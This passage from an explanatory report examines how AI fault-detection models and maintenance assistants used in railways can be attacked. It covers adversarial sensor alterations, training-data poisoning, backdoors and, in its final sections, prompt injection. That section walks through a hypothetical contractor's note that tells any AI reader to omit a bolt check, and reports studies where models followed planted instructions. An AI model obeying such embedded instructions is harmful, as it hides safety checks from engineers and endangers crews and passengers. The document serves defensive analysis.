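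Many industrial systems combine dozens of sensors, whereas a bearing model may use only one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant often used to compare diagnostic methods. The data covers 28 types of fault, and each sample held 32 successive measurements of 52 sensor values, or 1,664 numbers. On unaltered data, three neural networks gave the right diagnosis 89% to 91% of the time.

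The team scaled the data so that ε = 0.03 means a shift of 3% of a sensor's standard deviation, its typical variation. A one-step attack of this size reduced accuracy to 49–54%. When the attacker did not know the model and used a stand-in trained on its inputs and outputs, accuracy fell to 52–54%. Keeping the model secret therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who could observe its inputs and outputs.

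Unlike in the linear example, random noise also did considerable damage, reducing two of the three networks to about 55% at ε = 0.06. These networks may have been unusually fragile because they learned from clean simulated data. If so, an ageing sensor could cause some of the same errors, and testing with realistic noise would be useful even to operators who do not expect an attack.

A forecast of remaining useful life is a number rather than a category, so the attacker tries to make its error as large as possible. *RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four neural networks on 37 simulated aircraft engines from a NASA dataset. The networks' typical forecast error was between 5.8 and 7.9 operating cycles. Under the strongest attack with an alteration size of ε = 0.3, it rose to between 41 and 45 cycles. The abstract reports an increase of up to elevenfold, but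 the largest increase in the results for this alteration size is about sevenfold.

The errors went in both directions. For one engine, the forecast rose from 125 to 239 hours, which could delay an overhaul until after the engine fails. For another, it fell from 132 to 75 hours, which would bring the overhaul forward unnecessarily. In another case, one network's forecast stayed almost flat for more than 100 cycles before it began to fall, so an engineer following it would have seen little sign that the engine was aging.

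Kundu and colleagues call these alterations stealthy because the altered curves look similar to the originals. That is debatable, since a shift of 0.3 covers more than a third of the 0 to 0.8 scale on which they plot the readings. An engineer who saw only the altered curve might accept it, but one with a second source for the same measurement probably would not.

### Disturbing the sensor instead of the numbers

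In all these experiments, the attacker changed numbers in a computer, which allows a separate change to every reading but requires access to the data. Someone standing next to the machine could instead move, loosen or cover the sensor without knowing the model or having network access, but this is less precise. At the 12,000 readings a second that Chen and Yan used, a sample of 2,048 readings lasts about 0.17 seconds, and it would be extremely hard to shake a sensor exactly enough to produce the calculated pattern. A displaced sensor distorts everything it measures in roughly the same way, and the displacement stays visible to the next inspector.

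Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues tested five physical disturbances on a working fan in a Greek fibre factory during planned production stops. They had already trained four neural networks to recognise normal operation, a bearing fault, an unbalanced fan wheel and a cracked support, and did not retrain them for the tests. The networks used seven measures, including vibration, motor current, temperature and speed. Four of the five disturbances changed the fan itself, so the results for the most accurate network need some interpretation.

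| Disturbance | Most common diagnosis | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved and turned slightly | Normal (50%), cracked support (36%) | About half the diagnoses were false faults |
| One motor foot loosened | Cracked support (67%) | Wrong in detail, but the support was unstable |
| New bearing fitted to a worn shaft | Normal (69%) | Yes, the network missed a real defect |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault (61%) | Close enough to send a technician to the right place |
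| Weight added to the fan wheel | Unbalanced fan wheel (89%) | No, the wheel was unbalanced |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues treat all five disturbances as attacks that the network confuses with faults. They measure vulnerability by taking the percentage for the most common diagnosis of each disturbance and averaging the five, which gives about 67% for this network. A correct diagnosis of the unbalanced wheel therefore makes the network look more vulnerable. The important results for an operator are the displaced sensor, which produced false faults on an otherwise unchanged machine, and the badly fitted bearing, which the network mostly missed. Neither required an expert attacker, and a hurried technician could cause either by accident.

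The experiment did not test a displaced sensor on a machine that was already faulty, so it does not show that someone can hide a chosen fault by moving a sensor. It also used only one fan, so the percentages could differ on another machine, especially on a train, which passes over rail joints and switches.

### What an attacker would need outside the laboratory

To repeat the digital attacks on a railway, an attacker would have to gain access to the signal before the model processes it. Kim and colleagues assume a compromised device near the sensor, and Kundu and colleagues assume a device attached to the aircraft's internal data network. Neither team broke into such a system in its experiment. Chen and Yan calculate a separate alteration for each sample, so their attacker also has to receive each reading, calculate the alteration and pass on the altered version before the original is due.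 This is easier if the railway stores the readings and analyses them overnight.

Attackers often don't need to know the model, because they can use a stand-in. But the researchers built their stand-ins with very good data. In the Maryland experiment, for example, the stand-in was trained on recordings of the same motor and bearings as the real model. An outsider would have to use public laboratory data, which is unlikely to match a particular fleet of trains. Stolen maintenance data would remove much of this difficulty.

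The attacker also has to control enough of the inputs and keep them consistent. Pozdnyakov and colleagues let their attacker shift all 52 sensor values. In the linear example, an attacker who can reach only 100 of the 1,000 readings has to shift each by 0.5 instead of 0.05 to get the same result, which is much easier to notice. Some measures also depend on each other. The crest factor, one of the twelve figures in the Maryland experiment, is the peak of the vibration divided by its average strength. If an attacker changes the crest factor, peak and average strength separately, they may no longer match this formula, and a simple calculation would expose the change. Altering the raw signal avoids this, but a worn bearing may also run hot, so the attacker might have to falsify the temperature as well.

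Hiding a fault also takes longer than faking one. A single false alarm can take a train out of service, but a worn bearing produces new readings every day, so the attack must keep working. If an attack hides the fault in 95% of daily checks, and the checks are independent, the chance of hiding it for 30 days in a row is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The real chance could be higher, because an alteration that works today will often work tomorrow. A railway that waits for several alarms in a row before acting would make the fault even easier to hide.

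An attacker who can overwrite all the readings may not need gradients. They could replace a worn bearing's signal with an old recording of a healthy bearing, which the model would correctly classify as healthy. Small calculated changes are more useful when the attacker can alter only part of the signal, or when people or other software would notice a complete replacement. The experiments therefore measure how fragile the models are, but even a fairly robust model could fail if the railway does not protect the path from the sensor to the model.

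### Training the model on attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates altered examples and teaches the model to diagnose them correctly. Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe the total loss during training as

L(f(x), y) + λL(f(x′), y)

where x′ is the altered version of x, and λ sets how much weight the altered examples receive. The other symbols have the same meaning as before. A model with a low total loss has to give the right answer for both versions.

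The team tested this defence and several others on the simulated chemical plant. The table gives the accuracy of one of the team's three networks at ε = 0.15. "Stand-in" is the one-step attack built on a separate model. "Iterated" is the repeated gradient attack. "Smallest change" is the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that produces a wrong diagnosis.

| Defence | Normal data | Stand-in | Iterated | Smallest change |
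|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Noise-removing filter | 77% | 66% | 73% | 70% |
| Rounding to 32 levels | 82% | 44% | 42% | 77% |
| Defensive distillation | 91%, with slight noise | 32% | 81% | 32% |
| Adversarial training plus rounding to 256 levels | 89% | 74% | 48% | 81% |

Adversarial training gave the most even protection. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to every attack, but the share of wrong diagnoses on normal data rose from 10% to 23%. The operator would face these extra errors every day, even if nobody attacked. Against the iterated attack in the table, the trained network would be more accurate on average than one without this training only if more than a quarter of all samples were attacked. Average accuracy is not the only relevant measure, because an attacker would choose the few samples that matter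 most. Still, a railway that more than doubles its rate of wrong diagnoses to guard against a rare attack could easily end up less safe.

The loss of accuracy on normal data depends on how many kinds of alteration the training covers. When Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a network only on one-step attacks of size ε = 0.1, its accuracy on normal data stayed at 90%. But the network had no protection against attacks of size 0.05 or 0.2, and an attacker can choose the size.

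Kundu and colleagues report a much better trade-off between robustness and accuracy for their engine forecasts. Ordinary adversarial training raised the error on normal data by about 3.5% to 4.3%, while their own version, which also approximates the model's internal weights, raised it by 2.0% to 3.4%. With their version, the extra error that an iterated attack caused in one network fell from 20.12 cycles to 0.37, which the paper reports as a 54-fold improvement.

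This protection may not last. Kundu and colleagues argue that an attacker may not know about the approximated weights, but one who learned of them could calculate new alterations for the defended model. In one odd result, a defended network had an error of 5.65 cycles under a very large one-step attack (ε = 1.3), slightly below its error of 5.90 on normal data. A real worst-case alteration should not make forecasts better. The most likely explanation is that the attack no longer suited the defended network, perhaps because the team had calculated it for the original one.

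### Filters, attack detection and ensembles

Some defences clean the input before diagnosis. The noise-removing filter in the table is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct the original readings from noisy ones. It held up fairly well against all three attacks. However, it removed useful detail along with the attacker's changes, and accuracy on normal data fell as much as it did with adversarial training. Pozdnyakov and colleagues think a better autoencoder could do more, but note that attackers might target the autoencoder itself.

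Rounding sensor readings can erase an attacker's small changes, but it can also enlarge them. If the software rounds to the nearest 0.1, a reading of 0.52 that an attacker raises to 0.54 still becomes 0.5. But a reading of 0.54 raised to 0.56 becomes 0.6 instead of 0.5, so a shift of 0.02 grows to 0.1. This may be why rounding did well against the smallest-change attack, whose shifts it could often erase, and badly against the other two. Combining rounding with adversarial training preserved nearly all the accuracy on normal data, but accuracy under the iterated attack was still only 48%.

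Defensive distillation shows why a defence needs testing against more than one attack. It trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of on yes-or-no labels. The second network scored 81% under the iterated attack, but only 32% when an attacker who knew less about the network built a stand-in for it. Distillation had made the network's slopes hard to calculate without removing the weakness, a problem known as gradient masking, and the attacker could use the stand-in's slopes instead. Pozdnyakov and colleagues ran the same set of attacks against each defence, so even their better results may not hold against someone who designs an attack for the defence in use.

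Chen and Yan's proposed defence has a similar limit. They noticed that AlexNet, the network easiest to steer towards a chosen answer, was the only one without data normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each batch to a common average and spread. Adding normalisation to AlexNet made attacks succeed less often, but the five networks that already had it still gave a wrong diagnosis in at least 92% of the iterated attacks. Normalisation may make it harder to pass a fault off as healthy, but it does little to prevent confusion about which fault is present.

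A railway could also try training its fault detector to recognise attacks. For the factory fan, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues replaced the final stage of their network with a random forest and trained that stage on examples of real faults and the five disturbances. The new model could label a disturbance as such and reached 96.5% accuracy. However, the team knew the five disturbances in advance and had labelled examples of each. The test does not show whether the model would recognise a sixth, or whether an attacker could disguise one of the five. The team also notes that labelled examples of attacks are expensive to collect and that it trained each version only once.

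An attack detector can also raise false alarms. If a railway checked 10,000 samples a night and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones, staff would have to investigate about 100 false alarms each morning. A detector that looks for unnatural changes in the signal would also miss a replayed recording of a healthy bearing, unless it checked for repetition or compared the signal with an independent measurement.

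Using several models together might give more protection if they are of quite different kinds. In the Maryland experiment, different models failed on different samples, and Habibollahi Najaf Abadi suggests that an ensemble would prevent a dramatic loss of performance. But the random forest in that experiment, which is itself an ensemble, did worse under attack than a single decision tree, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.91. Its members were all trees trained on the same data, so they may have shared the same weak points.

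Even then, voting may help only slightly. Suppose three models each misclassify a faulty bearing as healthy in 40% of attacks. The majority would be wrong in 35% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 40% if they all failed on the same samples. The success of the stand-in attacks suggests that models often share their errors. The nearest-neighbour model that kept its score of 0.99 would be a good addition to such a group, although nobody in that experiment designed an attack specifically for it.

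## How can training data and maintenance records be corrupted?

To poison a model, an attacker needs access only while the railway collects its training data. The error then stays in the model until someone retrains it on clean records. An attacker who alters live readings must keep doing so for as long as the fault lasts.

The simplest method is to change a label, so that a failed machine is recorded as "healthy". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the readings but not the label. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, notes that such an attack survives inspections that would immediately expose a wrong label, because each record still matches its label. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular short pattern in a vibration signal, in which case it gives the answer the attacker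 chose.

### Why maintenance data are easy to corrupt

Railways have few records of parts that ran to failure, so each one has a large influence on a model trained on them. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (Landau, de Pater and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shortage for aircraft engines.

The labels in training data often come from repair notes. A technician writes "motor replaced, tested OK", and a clerk or a program later turns this into a fault code. The technician may not know that the note will be used to train a model, and the railway may not protect such notes as carefully as it protects software.

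Operators also have to retrain their models as equipment ages, and each retraining is another opportunity for bad data to enter. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites earlier work on a water-treatment testbed whose behaviour changed so much between two recording periods that a detector trained on the old data became useless.

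### Ten records out of ten thousand

Suppose a railway has 10,000 records of point machines, 50 of them failures, and someone relabels 10 of the failures as healthy. This changes 0.1% of all the records but 20% of the failure records. For this reason, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) defines one poisoning ratio for the whole training set and another for a single class.

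Which records an attacker changes matters as much as how many. Suppose 15 of the 10,000 records show a late hump in the motor current, and 12 of those 15 machines failed. A simple model would estimate the risk of failure at 12/15, or 80%, and with a limit of 50% it would raise an alarm. If the attacker relabels 10 randomly chosen failures as healthy, typically two or three of the 12 will change, and the estimate will fall to about 64%, which still raises an alarm. If the attacker takes all 10 from those 12, the estimate falls to 2/15, or 13%, and the model raises no alarm for the hump. It still detects every other kind of fault as well as before.

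Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, since a model wrong only about those 10 records would be 99.9% accurate. If the railway also took its test records from the corrupted database, it would count the 10 wrong answers as correct.

### How one missed fault trains the next model

A model can also corrupt its own training data. If it misses a stiff point machine, no alarm goes off, no crew visits, and the software stores that week's readings as healthy. When the model is next retrained, it learns from those readings that a stiff machine is normal. It then misses more stiff machines, and the software stores their readings as healthy too, adding them to the next training set.

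When the machine finally stalls, the railway records a failure, but that record corrects the model only if someone also relabels the data from the weeks before. The fault may never enter the database if a crew replaces the machine at its scheduled age or greases it during other work. Inspections provide labels that do not depend on the model, so trials like JR East's, which replace site visits with data analysis, also remove one way to stop the model's errors from returning to its training data.

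Some detectors learn only what normal operation looks like, which makes the effect easy to calculate. In the earlier example, a machine's current climbs steadily from 2.0 to 3.0 amperes over 50 weeks, and then the machine stalls. A detector that raises an alarm at 0.3 amperes above a fixed baseline of 2.0 would do so in week 15. If the detector instead resets its baseline every four weeks to the average of the previous four, the current is never more than 0.12 amperes above the baseline, and the machine stalls without warning. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it by feeding in false readings that change slowly enough.

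### Telling an attack from a mistake or from wear

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised logs, labelling errors, manipulated databases and unsafe retraining as ways training data can be corrupted. A false label has the same effect on the model whether someone entered it by accident or on purpose, so investigators need other evidence to tell whether it was deliberate.

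Drift is a real change in the equipment or its surroundings. If a technician measures the current with a separate instrument and gets the same high value, the machine has changed. If the readings differ, the sensor, its calibration or the stored data is wrong. Drift also tends to affect machines of the same type, age or location together.

Honest labelling errors are more likely than deliberate ones to follow working habits. For example, one depot may use the wrong code for every lock fault, or mistakes may increase on night shifts. Some honest errors will also label healthy machines as faulty. Signs of deliberate changes include errors that all hide the same fault, edits made long after a job closed, and a batch of edits from one account. Examining the removed part can show which label was right, but not why someone entered the wrong one. A clerk tidying up old fault codes could make edits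 that look much the same as an attacker's, so investigators may have to ask the people involved.

### Experiments with contaminated training data

The experiments below come from water treatment, factories, power grids and aircraft engines, not railways. Ozbek and colleagues used recordings from a water-treatment testbed to train 11 detectors on normal operation, and added records of cyber attacks to the "normal" data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the original training set. A fault detector that learns from healthy machines could be corrupted in the same way if its training data included faulty ones. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for five of the 11 detectors.

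| Detector | What it checks | Clean score | Attacks missed after clean training | Lowest score after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well a neural network can reconstruct a sequence of readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How close a reading's neighbours are, compared with theirs | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
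| Principal component analysis | Fit to the main patterns in all the data | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |

Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records cut the scores of the first three detectors by about half or more. Two of them compare each reading with a few similar training records, so a few bad records that resemble an attack can make it look normal. Principal component analysis summarises the whole training set, so a few bad records change it less. But the robust detectors missed more attacks even without the added records, so an operator who chose isolation forest for its stability would accept a high miss rate in everyday use.

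The results for the neighbour-based detectors may be too pessimistic. Ozbek and colleagues randomly split individual readings between training and testing, so a contaminated training record could come from almost the same moment as a test record. A new fault would probably not have such a close match in the training data. In another test, adding random noise to normal records did little harm, but the team tried only one noise level.

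Kravchik and colleagues used data from the same testbed to study attacks on a detector that is periodically retrained. Their attacker knew the detector and controlled one sensor. The operator retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm, so the attacker moved the readings gradually towards the false value they wanted the detector to accept. The simpler of the two attack methods succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and detector setting, using 1 to 39 poisoned sequences. On artificial signals, however, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data, which would give staff more time to notice.

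Earlier the same year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) had reported that a similar detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in this dataset. As with defensive distillation, resisting one set of attacks did not prove the detector robust. Detector settings also affected the results. When Kravchik and colleagues made the alarm limit stricter or had the detector examine longer sequences, the attacks needed more poison and some failed. Running two detectors together, one for short sequences and one for long ones, also made poisoning harder. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to fool the short-sequence detector alone, 5 to fool the long-sequence detector alone and 62 to fool both.

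Attackers can sometimes poison training data without access to a database. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) physically interfered with the vibration sensors of a system that monitors factory machines and learns on the device itself, poisoning the data it learned from.

### Backdoors and ready-made models

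To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern δ to some training examples, so that the model f learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern is present:

f(x + δ) = chosen answer

A backdoored model should still diagnose the readings x correctly when the trigger δ is absent. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) tested this on models that locate faults in a power grid. In one test, the trigger changed only one number in each input. As the poisoned share of the training data rose from 0% to 10%, the models increasingly placed triggered faults at a location the attacker had chosen, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same. A similar backdoor in a railway's model could send a crew to the wrong point machine.

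Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, made faults in a simulated power grid look like normal operation when the readings contained a trigger. They poisoned 10% to 40% of the training data and report that the attack worked even at 10%. Accuracy on clean data fell only from 87% to 84%, which an operator might mistake for ordinary variation. But their attacker had extensive access, including a part in training the model and later control over live readings to add the trigger. Someone with that much control might be able to alter the readings without a backdoor, although a backdoor could make the result more reliable.

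A model that a railway buys can also contain a backdoor. In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that classify time series, such as sensor signals, without access to the original training data. They generated a substitute dataset from unrelated data, and the models kept their accuracy on clean inputs. *BadTime* (2025) describes an earlier attack, BackTransfer, whose backdoor persisted when a pretrained model was adapted to new tasks. A backdoor may therefore survive fine-tuning on a railway's own clean records.

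Forecasting models are also vulnerable, which matters for predicting remaining useful life. *BadTime* extends backdoor attacks from forecasts of 12 time steps to forecasts of 720, and *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a defence.

The general language models behind maintenance assistants learn from far larger public collections, which model developers cannot check record by record. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. In a dataset of 400 million items, 0.01% is 40,000 items.

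### Training a model with other operators

Because failures are scarce, operators have good reason to pool their experience. Federated learning lets them do so without sharing raw data. Each operator trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting weights to a server. In the standard method, the server averages the weights in proportion to the size of each operator's dataset. An operator could therefore gain extra influence by exaggerating its number of records, unless the server could verify that number.

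Landau and colleagues tested this with six simulated airlines, each with data from one engine. The shared model's typical error was 9.9 flights, compared with an average of 15.8 for models that the airlines trained alone. When they added strong random noise to two airlines' data, the shared model's error rose to 12.3 flights. Giving more weight to models that performed well on the other airlines' data reduced it to 10.1. With only slight noise, however, this weighting produced a larger error than simple averaging, 12.9 flights compared with 10.2.

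The weighting method depends on a median, so it fails when more than half the airlines have noisy data. Random noise is easier to deal with than a deliberate attack. A malicious member could submit a model that performs well on everyone's ordinary data and fails only when a trigger is present, and nothing would lead the server to give it less weight. The same risk would apply if railway depots trained a model together.

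### What the safeguards would miss

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the usual defences against poisoning: validating training data carefully, searching automatically for suspicious records, and using training methods that tolerate some bad data. Controlling records and model versions can add protection, but none of these measures protects completely.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it would miss |
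|---|---|---|
| Record of where data came from and who edited it | Unexplained bulk edits, data from unknown devices | False entries by authorised staff, a disturbed sensor |
| Signed datasets and models | Changes after signing | Errors already present, including a supplier's backdoor |
| Protected test set | A general loss of accuracy | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests, rare faults |
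| Comparison with the previous model | Sudden changes in diagnosis | Slow poisoning, faults that both versions miss |
| Approval before retraining | Obvious labelling errors, unusual batches | Clean-label poisoning, a few bad records among thousands |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Nothing by itself, but it limits the damage after discovery | Poisoning that nobody discovers or that predates the saved versions |

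A digital signature lets the railway check whether a file has changed since someone signed it, but not whether its contents were true. A record of where data came from is more useful after an attack, because staff can use it to find and remove everything that came from a compromised account or device.

A protected test set should contain faults that a workshop has confirmed, and the people and software that prepare the training data should not be able to change the test set. If there are only 50 recorded failures, holding back 10 for testing removes a fifth of them from the training data, yet 10 are still too few to detect poisoning reliably. If poisoning reduced a model's true detection rate from 90% to 70%, the model would still find at least nine of the ten faults in 15% of such tests.

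Approval works better if reviewers know which records to check. A reviewer who checks 200 of the 10,000 records at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing any of the 10 false labels. In the example with the late hump, it would be better to check the 13 "healthy" records that most resemble confirmed failures, because they include all 10 false labels. *SAGE* also uses similarity to verified examples to clean training data.

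Detecting slow poisoning requires comparing each new model with an older one as well as with the one it replaces. In the example with the four-week baseline, each new baseline is at most 0.08 amperes above the last, but after ten retrainings the total rise is 0.76 amperes. An engineer would still have to find out whether the machine is wearing out, its normal behaviour has changed, or someone has falsified the readings.

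Rollback works only if the railway keeps old training data as well as old models. If it restores a clean model and then retrains it on the same bad records, the error returns. An old model may also be out of date, so the railway may need more inspections until it has a new one. If a tool searches past cases directly, as JR East's signalling-recovery tool does, the railway must also remove any false repair records from the database, because restoring the software leaves them in place.

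## How does prompt injection work against a maintenance assistant?

False repair records can mislead any tool that searches past cases. A language-model assistant is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it may follow instructions that someone has written into a record. Ordinary sentences can be enough, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate gradients or have access to the model or its training data.

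### Why a model may follow a document

When an engineer asks a RAG assistant a question, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt. The model receives the prompt as a single series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. A developer can put a heading such as "reference material" above the passages, but the heading is just more tokens. Training makes a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than a sentence in a manual, but this is a learned tendency that the right wording can overcome.

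David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). SQL is a language for querying databases, and an attacker who types part of a query into a web form can get poorly written software to run it. Developers can prevent this by keeping the query separate from the user's text, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Current language models have no equivalent separation, and David C thinks there is a good chance that they never will. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can get it to use authority that the attacker doesn't have.

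In direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction. Saburov (2026), in *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models*, gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose hidden standing instructions became public in early 2023 after a user typed such an instruction. An attacker would already need a login to do this to a railway's internal assistant. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction into material that the model will read later, and an innocent user's question brings it into the prompt, so the attacker may never use the assistant.

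### A contractor's fault note

Suppose a contractor's crew has repaired point machine 14 but skipped the bolts that hold the movable rails, and the contractor does not want anyone to check those bolts soon. Most of the crew's fault note is true and gives the date, the symptom and the part replaced. In one extra sentence, the crew instructs any software that later reads the note to leave the bolt check out of its advice on this machine.

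1. Two months later the machine draws too much current, and an engineer asks the assistant what to inspect.

2. The search step returns a manual page that lists five checks, two old repair records and the contractor's note, which ranks high because it really is about this machine and this symptom.

3. The software adds all four passages to the prompt.

4. The model follows the extra sentence and writes a clear, sensible list of four checks, without the bolts.

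5. The engineer copies the list into a work order. The crew completes all four checks and closes the job.

Neither the signalling nor the motor current is likely to reveal a loose bolt. An experienced engineer might notice that the fifth check is missing from the list.

The attack works only if the search retrieves the sentence and the model follows it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats these as separate problems and splits the hostile text into two parts, one to get the document retrieved and one to carry the instruction. Getting retrieved is hard for an outsider whose page competes with millions of others, but it takes the contractor almost no effort because the note is already part of the machine's records. Even so, search software usually cuts long records into passages, and the extra sentence could end up in one that the search does not return. Anyone who opens the note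 can also read the sentence, which is a risk that someone altering vibration readings does not take.

### Where hostile text can enter

Fault notes are only one possible source of injected text. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker using indirect injection needs only to place text somewhere the system will read it, such as an email, a document or a database record. A maintenance assistant may draw on all of these.

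| Source | Who can write to it | Why staff might miss the text |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | Technicians, contractors | Few people reread old reports |
| Supplier manuals | Manufacturers, translators, anyone who can alter the file | They run to hundreds of pages, and a file can contain text that the screen does not show |
| Scanned drawings | Design offices, archives | Faint or tiny lettering becomes ordinary text when software reads the scan |
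| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant may read attachments that nobody opens |
| Log fields | Anyone who can name a device or send it a message | Staff search logs for one entry and skip the rest |

The warning about scanned drawings applies to images in general. Saburov notes that once software has extracted text from an image, the model treats it like any other text. The same is true of transcribed speech. JR East's newer recovery tool writes its log from radio calls, so words spoken on the radio also become part of a model's input. It is not known whether that tool would follow a spoken instruction.

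### Would cutting off the internet help?

SMRT says that Jarvis's chatbot is not connected to the internet. This would keep hostile web pages out of its prompts and could block some ways of stealing data. Isolating the chatbot would not be enough to stop one attack that Saburov describes, in which an injected instruction makes the assistant include an image link in its answer, and the user's browser sends private data to the attacker when it loads the image. To prevent this, the engineer's computer would also have to be unable to reach the attacker's server.

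Isolating the assistant from the internet also makes it harder for outsiders to improve an attack, because they cannot try different wordings and see how it responds. But isolation does not protect against anyone whose text ends up in the railway's own records. The contractor's note enters the database by an authorised route, and the check is then left out of an ordinary work order. *AI Insights*, a UK government guidance page updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots.

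### False documents without instructions

An assistant can leave out the bolt check for other reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | What the records contain | What the model does | How staff could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The correct five checks | Drops one by mistake | Compare the answer with the manual |
| False document | A forged bulletin that cancels the bolt check | Summarises the bulletin correctly | Ask the bulletin's supposed author |
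| Injection | The correct five checks and a planted instruction | Follows the instruction | Read all the retrieved text |

A model that resisted every injected instruction could still repeat the forged bulletin, because the bulletin contains no instructions. Researchers call planting such documents knowledge poisoning. Unlike training-data poisoning, it does not change the model, and removing the document ends the attack.

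In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on general-knowledge questions, using a collection of 2.68 million passages. For each question, the attacker added five documents that supported a chosen wrong answer. Without a defence, the assistant gave that answer 79% of the time. The team then added a screen for incoming documents, a step that ranked retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seemed, and a vote among three language models from different developers. Together these cut the attack's success rate to 1%.

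In the next test, the attacker adapted by changing the format of the documents but not their false claims. All 500 test documents then passed the first screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against an assistant with no defence in the same test. The vote did not help because all three models read the same poisoned passages. In some tests, agreement between the models reached 0.96 out of a maximum of 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time, so an operator should not treat such agreement as confirmation of a diagnosis.

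With the defence in place, attacks succeeded 13% of the time when one in five retrieved passages was false and 42% of the time when two in five were. Rare railway faults are therefore especially vulnerable. If the database holds only three genuine cases of a fault, two forged ones could make up 40% of the retrieved passages, whereas for a common fault they would have to outrank dozens of genuine records.

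In one alternative, which Mohanty and colleagues consider more principled, the model answers from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers. Its designers can calculate how many false passages it tolerates. This method suits questions that several passages answer in the same way. It would suit the contractor case less well, because only the manual page contains the full list of checks, and the answers from the other three passages could outvote the answer from that page.

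Defences can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. Some defences stopped certain attacks but led the model to give the attacker's answer in cases where it had not done so without the defence. The usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, does not show these new errors. An operator testing such a defence should therefore also run it on clean records and count the new mistakes.

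### A test on maintenance work orders

The experiment closest to the contractor case comes from general industry, not railways. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models produce six kinds of industrial document, including maintenance work orders written from sensor logs and technicians' notes. They planted instructions either in the source documents or at the end of the prompt. On work orders, instructions to falsify information succeeded in 97% of trials, but instructions to omit it succeeded in only 27%, the lowest rate for any of the six tasks. On quality-control reports, omission succeeded in 78% of trials.

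The contractor's attack aims to cause an omission, so 27% is the more relevant figure. That figure is for a single reading of the note, but the note stays in the database and can be retrieved again. If the search retrieved it for half of the questions about the machine, each question would have a 13.5% chance of producing an incomplete list. Over ten independent questions, the chance of at least one incomplete list would be 77%. Real answers would be less independent, since a model that ignores the sentence once will often ignore it again.

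The contractor could instead try falsification and have the assistant record the bolts as already checked. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works so well because a request to correct a wrong value looks like normal office work, while a demand to abandon the task looks suspicious.

Attack success depended more on the model than on the task. Across all tasks and types of instruction, attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small models that anyone can download, 56% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The paper is inconsistent about which version of Sonnet was tested. Even the Claude model followed 45% of the instructions to falsify. In one test it rejected a planted price and reported the attempt. In another it warned that a confidential reference number did not belong in the document, but repeated the number in the warning.

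A railway that wants to isolate its assistant by running it on its own computers may have to use a downloadable model, and so give up some resistance to injection. Newer and larger downloadable models may do better than the three in this test, but a later experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model shows that size alone doesn't ensure resistance.

The percentages are rough. Watson and colleagues used invented documents, tested no defences and did not check whether the models' work was correct without an attack, so some of the omissions may have been ordinary errors. The design they describe would produce 4,500 attack trials, but they report 3,000.

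### From answers to actions

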